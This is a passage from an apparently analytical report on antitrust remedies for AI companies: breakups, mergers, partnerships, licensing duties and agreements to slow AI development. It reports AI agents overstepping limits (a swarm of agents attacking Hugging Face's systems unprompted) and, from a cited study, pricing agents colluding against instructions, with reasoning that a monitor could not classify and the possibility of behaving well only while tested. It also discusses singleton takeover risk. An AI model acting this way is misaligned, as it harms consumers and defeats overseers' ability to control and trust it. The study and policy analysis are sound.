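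Courts are more willing to order a breakup when it would separate companies that used to be independent. Google built Chrome itself. It bought the businesses that became DFP and AdX, but by the time of the trial it had spent years combining them with each other and with its other systems. Brinkema also did not find those purchases anticompetitive on their own. A company can therefore become harder to divide while a case is pending just by developing its products, even if it doesn't intend to.

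Breakups also require a judge to predict how an industry will develop. Mehta wrote that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte". Both judges recognised that AI made such predictions less reliable. The drawbacks of dividing a company come early and the benefits may take years to appear, so the case for a breakup is weaker when a technology might transform the market in the meantime. A judge can strengthen a conduct remedy later if it turns out to be too weak.

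The government's main objection was that nobody could trust Google to follow such rules. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes Brinkema's answer that neither distrust nor a wish for certainty can justify a forced sale. Courts presume that companies will obey their orders, and they can punish companies that don't. Microsoft's late and incomplete compliance in Europe is a reason to doubt that presumption. Courts also couldn't rely on it against an organisation with a decisive strategic advantage, because they could no longer punish that organisation.

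### Europe's Google decisions

The European Commission can fine a company without convincing a judge first, but it has been no faster. In November 2010 it opened an investigation into whether Google favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. It fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

Another dispute concerns Google's contracts from 2006 to 2016 that limited which search advertisements other websites could show. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019, and a lower EU court annulled the fine in September 2024. On 12 November 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the EU's highest court, recommended that the court overturn the annulment and send the case back. Her advice is not binding, but if the court follows it, the lower court will have to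 reconsider conduct that ended a decade ago.

The Commission has been more open than the American judges to breaking up Google. When it fined the company €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025, it took the preliminary view that only a sale of part of the business would remove Google's conflicts of interest. Google answered with a proposal that did not include a sale.

### Meta and the changing market

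The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to protect a monopoly. The agency had cleared both purchases at the time. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 after a six-week trial. He found that Meta had no monopoly, so he did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition.

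The FTC said Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for "personal social networking", which meant sharing with friends. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. Judge Boasberg agreed with Meta in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), because the apps had become so similar. Only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram, went to content from friends. Most of what replaced it was short videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm. Boasberg also examined what people did when one of the apps was unavailable, for example after India banned TikTok.

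Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the wider market, less than the 33% that Learned Hand had said in *Alcoa* was too low for a monopoly. Boasberg considered it debatable whether YouTube belonged in the market, but even without YouTube, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, which was still too low and was falling.

The date for which the FTC had to prove a monopoly mattered as much as the definition of the market. The agency's statute lets it seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg required proof that Meta had monopoly power in 2025, not just in 2012 or 2014. His 2021 and 2022 opinions on the FTC's complaints did not mention TikTok, but by 2025 it was Meta's strongest competitor.

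Under this rule, a company that breaks the law to protect a monopoly can escape an FTC order if the monopoly ends before trial. That would not help an AI company whose lead was still growing, but such a company might benefit from how fast AI products change, because the FTC's market definition could be out of date by trial. The agency would then have to prove it again with new evidence on how customers choose among the products then on sale.

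### Whether markets corrected themselves

TikTok and ChatGPT are the strongest evidence that markets can correct themselves. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million American users a month by the beginning of 2025. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users a day at the end of 2024, two years after its release. Neither came from a court order, and if a judge had split Meta in 2021 to restore competition in sharing with friends, the breakup would have addressed an activity that was already becoming less important. The National Law Review's first article on the advertising ruling broadly agrees, and argues that the bar for breakups should be high and that courts should stop proven misconduct and supervise the company.

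Others think the courts acted too late. Mehta found that Google's contracts had frozen the search market for more than a decade, and that Google still had no true competitor in 2025. A company can use the profits from such a period to enter the next market. In *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Dreid (2026) quotes the states' argument that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." Montoya (2026) concludes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the search and advertising rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies.

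The search case helped AI companies before Mehta ordered any remedy. Weeks before the 2025 hearing, Google wrote to three of its Android partners and waived contract terms that limited their freedom to install and promote rival AI assistants. Like IBM when it decided to price software separately, Google made room for competitors while facing a court. The waivers made it easier for phone makers to offer other AI products, but they cannot explain ChatGPT's success, since it was already popular.

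TikTok and ChatGPT succeeded because Meta and Google could not stop them from raising money, hiring engineers and reaching users. A singleton could stop a newcomer from doing any of these things. People who trust markets to correct themselves can accept a ten-year delay if customers eventually get better choices, but under a singleton those choices might never come.

### Case lengths and AI progress

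The table below measures four cases from the complaint to the ruling on remedies, or to the end of the case if there was no remedy. It then applies the four-month doubling time used earlier to illustrate how leads grow. After *m* months, capability would have grown by a factor of

2^(*m*/4).

| Case | Complaint | Remedy or end | Months | Doublings | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | January 1982 (dropped) | 156 | 39 | About 550 billion |
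| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | 53 | 13.3 | About 10,000 |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 58 | 14.5 | About 23,000 |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | September 2026 | 43 | 10.8 | About 1,700 |

The advertising case took 43 months and nine days. Rounded up to 44 months, that is 11 doublings at one every four months, or a factor of 2,048. This calculation is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether capability will keep doubling every four months for years, or what a 2,000-fold increase would mean in practice. The IBM row shows how quickly the formula produces absurd numbers. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, and if capability doubled every eight months instead, the factor over 44 months would be only about 45.

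Comparing the case with actual model releases is rougher but safer. The government filed the advertising case seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and Brinkema ruled on remedies in the same month GPT-6 Astra came out.

A lead also does not necessarily grow during a long case, since the ratio between developers stays the same if they all keep the same pace. But in the earlier example, where the leader speeds up and the follower never does, the ratio would reach 4,096 to 1 after 44 months.

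The table also leaves out appeals and the time needed to carry out a remedy. Google may need another 15 months to finish the changes that Brinkema ordered. It is also hard to save time by shortening the proceedings. Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to be split only 25 months after the complaint, but the appeals court overturned his order, partly because he had skipped a hearing on the remedy.

### Preliminary injunctions and interim measures

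An American judge can act much sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. According to Boasberg's opinion, the FTC's statute requires only a "proper showing" for a preliminary injunction, but "proper proof" for a permanent one. The agency uses preliminary injunctions mostly to stop mergers before they close.

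The Justice Department got such an order against Microsoft before its main case began. In October 1997 it complained that Microsoft was violating its 1995 consent decree by requiring computer makers to take Internet Explorer with Windows 95. Fifty-two days later, Jackson ordered Microsoft to stop. The appeals court reversed the order about six months after that, in June 1998, partly because he had not given Microsoft proper notice that he was considering it.

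The European Commission can order interim measures if it finds an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, but it has rarely done so. In July 2001 it ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales in Germany, to license its map of sales districts to competitors. An EU judge suspended the order the next month, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003.

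The Commission did not use the power again until October 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in contracts with six makers of television boxes and modems. The order came 16 weeks after the investigation formally opened, which is less than one doubling if the doubling time is four months. A year later Broadcom gave binding commitments to end the practice, and the Commission closed the case.

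National authorities in Europe have similar powers, and the Italian authority used them in a dispute about AI. In July 2025 it began investigating how Meta had added its own AI assistant to WhatsApp. In November it extended the investigation to new terms that would keep competing chatbots off the service, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms. The order came about five months after the investigation began and about four weeks after the extension.

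Broadcom and Meta had both restricted other companies through written terms, which an authority can read quickly, suspend, and later restore if the suspension was a mistake. This kind of order would work well against exclusive contracts for AI chips. An authority that heard about such contracts early might stop them within four or five months, before finishing its investigation. But it would still need evidence of a probable violation, and a laboratory that kept its AI to itself would not provide that evidence.

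## Mergers, partnerships and breakups of AI companies

Merger control is the one part of antitrust law that applies before a company becomes dominant. The authority predicts what would happen if two companies combined, and the companies usually have to wait for its decision. Delay therefore hurts the buyer, whereas it helped Google in the search case.

### How merger control works

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government of large deals before completing them. The basic threshold in 2026 was about $134 million. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, and the Justice Department or the FTC can extend the wait by demanding internal documents. If the agency objects, it can ask a federal judge to block the deal under section 7 of the Clayton Act. It must show that the deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create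 a monopoly, but it need not prove misconduct.

Deals between close competitors are the easiest to block. Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026) describes the FTC's case against Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesive and wanted to buy the maker of Liquid Nails. The two brands had more than 80% of the market for construction adhesives sold in shops, and the companies described each brand as the other's top competitor in their own documents. The judge blocked the deal. If OpenAI tried to buy Anthropic, the government could bring a similar case.

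State governments can also challenge mergers. In 2026, twelve states sued to stop Paramount Skydance from buying Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department had closed its review, and they obtained a settlement with conditions. California could similarly challenge an AI company that has political allies in the federal government.

The European Commission can block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, even if the buyer and the target are not competitors. National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an EU court upheld a ban on a hotel-booking platform's purchase of a flight-booking company. The deal would have raised the platform's market share by less than one percentage point, but the court accepted that it would entrench a dominant position. The Commission might use the same reasoning to stop a dominant AI developer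 from buying a company that builds training environments, even though the two sell different things.

### Nvidia, Arm, Cursor and Hugging Face

Merger control had its clearest success in the AI industry when Nvidia dropped its purchase of Arm, a British chip designer. Nvidia had agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm, which licenses its processor designs to much of the industry, including Nvidia's competitors. Authorities feared that Nvidia would withhold new designs from those competitors or learn their plans. The UK and the EU were already investigating the $40 billion deal when the FTC raised its own concerns, according to Next INpact's *Rachat d'ARM par NVIDIA*. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later, before any court had ruled.

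The antitrust case against Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm kept Nvidia from controlling one important input, but it didn't limit Nvidia's growth. Arm stayed independent, and Nvidia still became the dominant supplier of AI chips by selling more of its own.

A larger purchase went through quickly. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a popular assistant for programmers. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) notes that Cursor competed with OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools but relied heavily on their models. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A purchase of that size could not lawfully close until the waiting period had ended, so by then the federal agencies had passed up the chance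 to stop it in advance.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor would have been hard to challenge on antitrust grounds. SpaceX's AI business had few corporate customers, and Cursor gave it access to a large group of programmers, while Cursor gained a huge supply of chips. A purchase that strengthens the fourth or fifth competitor may make it less likely that a single developer will dominate.

Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which runs the site where developers share open-weight models and datasets, raises harder questions. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI that it could use against rivals, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says Hugging Face would keep working with other chipmakers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets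 First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the deal still needed regulatory clearance in early December 2026 and that Nvidia hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027.

The danger is moderate because model weights are files that developers could move to another site if Nvidia began to favour its own chips. A condition requiring equal treatment would be easy to write, but someone would have to watch for small changes in how the site ranks and recommends models.

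### Partnerships and shared investors

Many of the most important deals in AI are investments and partnerships rather than mergers. A cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer spends much of the money on the investor's computers, and the two remain separate. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, lists the CMA's worries, including that companies holding scarce inputs might restrict access to protect themselves. She thinks antitrust action against Nvidia has largely stalled, and that governments eager to build AI infrastructure may now be unwilling to revive it.

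In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The investors had obtained rights to a share of revenue, some influence over the developers' decisions, and access to confidential technical information. The staff warned that the developers might find it hard to change cloud providers, and that other AI companies might have trouble getting chips and engineers. But the staff accused nobody of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that month, dissented from the report's discussion of possible harms.

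Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent about 15 months deciding whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger. British law distinguishes three degrees of control over a company: material influence, de facto control and a controlling interest. Moving up from one to the next can count as a merger. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not reached de facto control, so it had no merger to review and never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition.

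Microsoft received a 27% stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft lose last chance to avoid a trial with Elon Musk*. The same few investors have also funded OpenAI's main competitor. The table gives stakes and commitments as of the dates shown, but later funding rounds have changed some of them.

| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
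| Microsoft | 27% (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) |
| Nvidia | $30 billion (February 2026) | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) | $8 billion (November 2024) |
| Google | None | About 14% (early 2025) |

Owning a stake in a competitor weakens a company's incentive to compete with it. Suppose a customer worth $100 in profit switches from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude. If Google owns 14% of Anthropic, $14 of that profit belongs to Google, so it loses $86 instead of $100. The effect is small at 14% and would be much larger at 40%. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases of shares as well as whole companies, so an authority could challenge a stake that gave one investor real influence over two leading laboratories.

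Such influence has limits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Microsoft's response to Altman's dismissal showed that a company could take over a laboratory faster by hiring its staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so it was never tested whether an authority could have stopped most of a leading laboratory's staff from changing employers in a week.

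In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI developer, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the deal was a merger under British law but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

American notification rules, which cover purchases of shares and assets, are easier to avoid. An exclusive patent licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, and hiring people does not count. In 2025 Google licensed technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive without buying any of its shares. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups* quotes Ferguson as saying in January 2026 that the FTC was beginning to examine whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review.

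The biggest test so far is Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives reported values of $17 billion to $20 billion. The Justice Department soon began investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid review. It might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*.

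Two senators have called such deals "de facto mergers", though their effects differ. Some leave an empty company behind, but Groq still sells cloud computing and in August was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia. A fine would do little to deter Nvidia, which is worth $5.4 trillion. Congress could instead require large companies to notify the authorities before licensing a competitor's main technology and hiring much of its staff within the same year. The authorities would then have time to object before the staff moved.

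### Private lawsuits

Competitors and customers can sue under American antitrust law without waiting for the government, and can recover three times their losses if they win. In August 2025 Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They allege that Apple shut out competing chatbots such as xAI's Grok by building ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. Apple and OpenAI say the arrangement was never exclusive.

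Apple left the case in September 2026. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the claims against OpenAI would continue. The judge has set a jury trial for 15 March 2027 and expects it to last three or four days, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). OpenAI has asked him to rule in its favour without a trial. Koenig (2026) reports in *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* that Musk's companies answer that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive and how much of the market it closed off.

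The ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft over its exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI have had less success. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft seeks dismissal of antitrust claims involving OpenAI pricing*, Microsoft argued that they had bought only from OpenAI and that their claims of harm were speculative. Dreid (2026), in *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, reports that in September 2026 the judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim.

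Private suits can expose contracts that authorities have overlooked. But private plaintiffs can settle on any terms they like. Apple's settlement with Musk's companies is confidential, and it may have satisfied them without making it easier for other chatbots to compete.

### The case for leaving AI companies alone

The law professor Jonathan Barnett thinks authorities have been far too quick to suspect partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares the authorities to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that a partnership lets each company do what it does best, with the cloud company supplying money and computers and the AI developer doing research. Most developers work with several cloud companies, which makes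 it hard for any one investor to lock out the others' customers.

Barnett also points out that technology leaders have often fallen. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, similarly told the European Commission in 2024 that data from older businesses could not be the decisive advantage regulators feared, because OpenAI had got ahead of Google and Meta despite their enormous stores of data.

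These are good arguments about the existing partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have paid for their early training runs without Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and a strict ban on such investments might have left Google with two fewer serious competitors. Barnett's examples are less reassuring about the risk of a singleton, because Nokia, BlackBerry, Meta and Google all failed to stop a newcomer.

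The consequences of a wrong decision also differ. A developer whose partnership is wrongly blocked can look for another investor, but an authority that wrongly allows a purchase putting two leading laboratories under the same control might be unable to reverse it later. This supports strict review of mergers between the few leading developers and lighter review of investments in companies further behind.

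### What a breakup would divide

AT&T's local telephone networks were already in separate places, so a court could assign each region to a new company. An AI laboratory has no obvious dividing lines. Its main assets are compute, staff, data, distribution (its apps, customers and brand) and model weights, and a court's attempt to split them would affect each one very differently.

**Compute.** Chips are physical objects, so the court could give half to each successor. If the compute that a developer puts into its best model grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the court divides it into *n* equal parts, each successor falls behind the undivided company's schedule by

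12 × ln *n* / ln *g* months.

Epoch AI has estimated growth of roughly four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold, losing half the compute costs a little over five months.

| Equal parts | Compute grows fivefold a year | Threefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 25 months | 40 months |

This assumes that each successor's compute keeps growing at the old rate, that each spends the same share of it on training, and that the split does not slow research in any other way. All three assumptions could be wrong. Investors might offer less to two halves than to one leader, and both successors would pay for experiments that one company used to run once. On the other hand, Goldstein and Salib's rule that a thousandfold increase in compute doubles performance implies that a company with half the compute still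 gets about 93% of the performance.

A five-month delay matters a great deal if the race is close. The leading laboratories were only a few months apart in 2026, so splitting the first would probably have put an undivided competitor in the lead. But if a laboratory were two years ahead, splitting it would create two leaders, each about 19 months ahead of everyone else.

A court that breaks up an AI company can assign employees to each successor but can't make them stay. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the researchers might regroup at whichever successor looked stronger. One successor might also license the other's technology and hire its best people, as Nvidia did with Groq. An effective breakup order would have to forbid such deals for some years.

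**Data and distribution.** After a breakup, both successors can have a full copy of the training data, apart from private customer records, which raise privacy problems. Distribution is harder to share because only one successor can keep the ChatGPT name, and most customers would probably stay with it. The other could be left with half the chips and very little revenue to replace them.

If an AI laboratory is split into two companies, each can have the laboratory's best model, because copying the weights is quick and costs almost nothing. But the companies would then own copies of the same system, so any hidden fault in it would be in both copies.

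Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. The chance that two models are both faulty is 10% if they are copies and 1% if they were built independently. With independent models, at least one would usually be sound and could help people detect or resist a faulty one. But the chance that at least one is faulty rises from 10% to 19%. Independent models are therefore safer if the main danger is having no sound model left, and riskier if a single faulty model could cause a catastrophe.

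The two copies become different systems only as their owners retrain them. Light retraining changes a model's manner and some of its skills but keeps most of what it learned before. A new model trained from scratch would differ more, unless both companies used the old model to write the training problems and grade the answers. Its faults could then pass to both companies' new models. A court that wanted two independent systems might have to give the weights to one company and a larger share of the chips to the other, then forbid them to share training material.

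A breakup could also leave the new companies with the same owners, and so with less reason to compete hard. In an ordinary spin-off, every shareholder receives the same percentage of each new company, as John D. Rockefeller did when the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. If a court split OpenAI in two that way, Microsoft would own 27% of both companies. To prevent this, the court would also have to make large investors choose one company to own.

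### Making the leader share

Instead of breaking up a laboratory, a government could make it license its technology. Free licences to AT&T's patents helped many new companies in the 1950s. Those licences only gave permission to use inventions that were already public, whereas licensing a model's weights means handing over a working system, and nobody can take back a file that the recipient has copied.

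A government could reduce the danger by requiring disclosure only after a delay. If a laboratory had to license each model to qualified competitors a year after training it, the competitors would never be more than a year behind in models. With a four-month doubling time, that would cap the leader's advantage at

2^(12/4) = 8

times their capability. The rule would need a way to discover models that the laboratory never sold, and competitors would still need enough compute to run what they received.

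Sharing weights also spreads dangerous abilities. The owner of a model can often train away its safeguards, and a model that finds flaws in software for defenders can find them for attackers. Each extra owner is another target for thieves, too. If every owner has an independent chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* owners does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

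If *p* is 5%, this is 5% for one owner, about 10% for two and 40% for ten. People who fear misuse more than a singleton may reasonably prefer one well-guarded copy.

A duty to sell access to a model keeps its weights in one place. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose such a duty, called "Neutral Inference", for AI providers that other companies have come to depend on. (Inference means running a trained model to answer a request.) They worry that a provider will invite software companies to build on its model, then compete with them and quietly give them worse service, for instance through slower answers, tighter limits or late access to new features, perhaps without ever changing the posted price.

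The duty would apply only if three conditions held. Other products must rely on the service and be costly to move elsewhere, the provider must compete with its own customers, and it must be able to treat them worse without changing its prices. The provider would then have three obligations:

- It must give outside customers service as good as its own products get, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk.
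- It must keep records of how its AI chooses among tools and services, so that auditors can see whether it favours its own.
- It must offer non-discriminatory terms to similar buyers.

Auditors would test the first obligation with repeated requests from the same region, at the same load and service level. They might measure the response time that only the slowest 5% of requests exceed. A gap of more than 15% that persisted over a rolling seven-day window would call for an explanation. Besanson and Celani accept that a company's own products may be faster for innocent reasons, such as sitting in the same data centre, so auditors must distinguish these from deliberate delay. The tests could produce results in weeks, much faster than a monopoly trial.

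OpenAI's break with Cursor shows where such a duty would cause disputes. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Firms Drop Apple Antitrust Suit but Continue Case Against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. OpenAI also sells a coding tool that competes with Cursor. An auditor would have to decide whether OpenAI was responding to a real risk or making an excuse, which a speed test can't settle.

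Neutral Inference would probably need a new law in the United States. Besanson and Celani recognise that the *Trinko* decision makes judges reluctant to order companies to deal with competitors. They find a better fit in the EU, whose Digital Markets Act already imposes fairness duties on the largest platforms. Even there, Neutral Inference would cover only how a provider treats outside customers relative to its own products. It would not stop a laboratory from reserving its best model for internal research, which is the more likely path to a decisive strategic advantage.

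### Separating layers of the industry

The law of railways, banks and telephone networks offers another approach. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) want to apply this tradition to AI. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing.

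The tools they consider include structural separation, which bars a company in one layer from competing in another; rules on equal access and prices; and requirements that let customers combine different companies' products. They prefer such rules to antitrust suits because the rules apply in advance. They reject the argument that AI changes too fast for regulation, because the layers have stayed fairly stable even though the models may change every few months.

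Separation could reduce the risk of a singleton if it kept model developers from owning large amounts of compute. A developer that rents its chips depends on a supplier with its own interests, and that supplier could see a sudden increase in the developer's use of them. A company that owns its chips, cloud and models could speed up its research without any outsider noticing.

Evidence from 2026 suggests a limit to what splitting the layers of the AI industry into separate companies could achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic relied largely on other companies' computers and still led the field for most of the year, so renting compute does not stop a developer from pulling ahead. Separation would also weaken Google, which owns all the layers and is one of the few companies able to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic.

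### Whether separately owned systems would stay independent

All these remedies assume that systems with different owners will compete. Researchers have tested that assumption in simulated markets where AI agents set prices for rival companies. *Position* (2026), a paper by researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal, IBM Research and Tara Research, used agents built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The agents tended to settle on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages, even when instructed not to collude.

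The game is a standard one in economics. If company *i* charges *p*ᵢ, its sales, with the scaling constants left out, are

*q*ᵢ = exp((*a*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/*μ*) / (Σⱼ exp((*a*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)/*μ*) + exp(*a*₀/*μ*)),

where *a*ᵢ is the quality of its product, *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and a larger *μ* means that customers see the products as more different. Take two companies with a cost of 1 per item, *a*ᵢ = 2, *a*₀ = 0 and *μ* = 0.25. Under ordinary competition each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223 per round. If both charge 1.92, each earns 0.337, about half as much again.

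Each company is tempted to cheat. If one cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns 0.412 in that round. But if its competitor then returns to the competitive price for good, the cheat earns only 0.223 from the next round on. Where δ is again the weight on the next period relative to the present one, staying with the high price pays if

δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4.

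An AI agent that changes its prices every few minutes would hardly discount the next round, so its δ would be close to 1 and it would have little reason to cheat.

Human managers can reason the same way, and the law mostly lets them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 require agreement or coordination, and matching a competitor's price is not enough. According to the paper, the law tolerates this only because people find it difficult to sustain high prices without talking to each other. If AI agents can do so easily, they harm customers as a cartel would, but prosecutors have no messages to use as evidence of an agreement.

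The researchers could steer the agents' written reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model that analysed the text could not tell the difference. They therefore propose that AI agents pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect markets. A weakness of this proposal is that an agent might recognise a test and compete only while it lasts.

Critics say such experiments are too simple because real markets have unpredictable demand, new competitors and many products, which make silent cooperation harder. The researchers reply that real markets also have stable sets of competitors and regular seasonal patterns, which make cooperation easier. Neither side can settle this with a simulation. The result also concerns prices, which every agent can see, whereas two systems trying to take power together would have to trust each other about actions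 they could not observe and about who would be in charge afterwards.

Still, a breakup would at first create something close to the experiment's setup, with copies of one model working for different owners who have told them to compete. The researchers also report early signs that they can steer such agents towards competition in a way that carries over to new situations. A court could require such retraining before a divided laboratory's successors began operating, and could test the two models against each other as well as separately.

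## Agreements between rivals to slow down

Antitrust law tries to keep several developers competing, but competition may push each of them to take less care. A laboratory that spends six extra months testing a model risks losing customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. If the developer that takes the most risks gets furthest ahead, rules that protect competition could bring about a dominant system sooner.

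The developers could try to escape this pressure by slowing down together. But section 1 of the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, with no exception for dangerous products. Felstead adds in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of an antitrust case can deter even lawful cooperation.

### Amodei's proposal

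On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that progress has sped up since the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers in July without anyone asking them to. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for safety research.

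Under Amodei's plan, laboratories would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, and governments would later negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

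An antitrust waiver that let AI companies talk to each other would be much narrower than one that let them agree to limit progress. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about the broader exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Amodei also says that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would appeal to anyone who worries that careful companies will lose to less careful ones. But a cartel offers its members the same benefit, since they can all do less without losing customers to each other.

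### How a court would judge an agreement

A court would first ask whether the companies agreed on anything. Matching a competitor is not in itself an agreement, so if Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI then decides on its own to do the same, neither breaks the law. A plaintiff needs evidence of what the Supreme Court in 1984 called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

Evidence of an agreement can be indirect. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight, asking them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. They largely did so, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that the distributors had discussed it with each other.

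The agreement must also restrain competition, which it can do by limiting output, quality or the pace of innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that plaintiffs could describe a pacing agreement as either a restriction of output or a deal to slow innovation.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, including most deals between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide customers. They weigh others under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show substantial harm to competition. The defendant may then show a competitive benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

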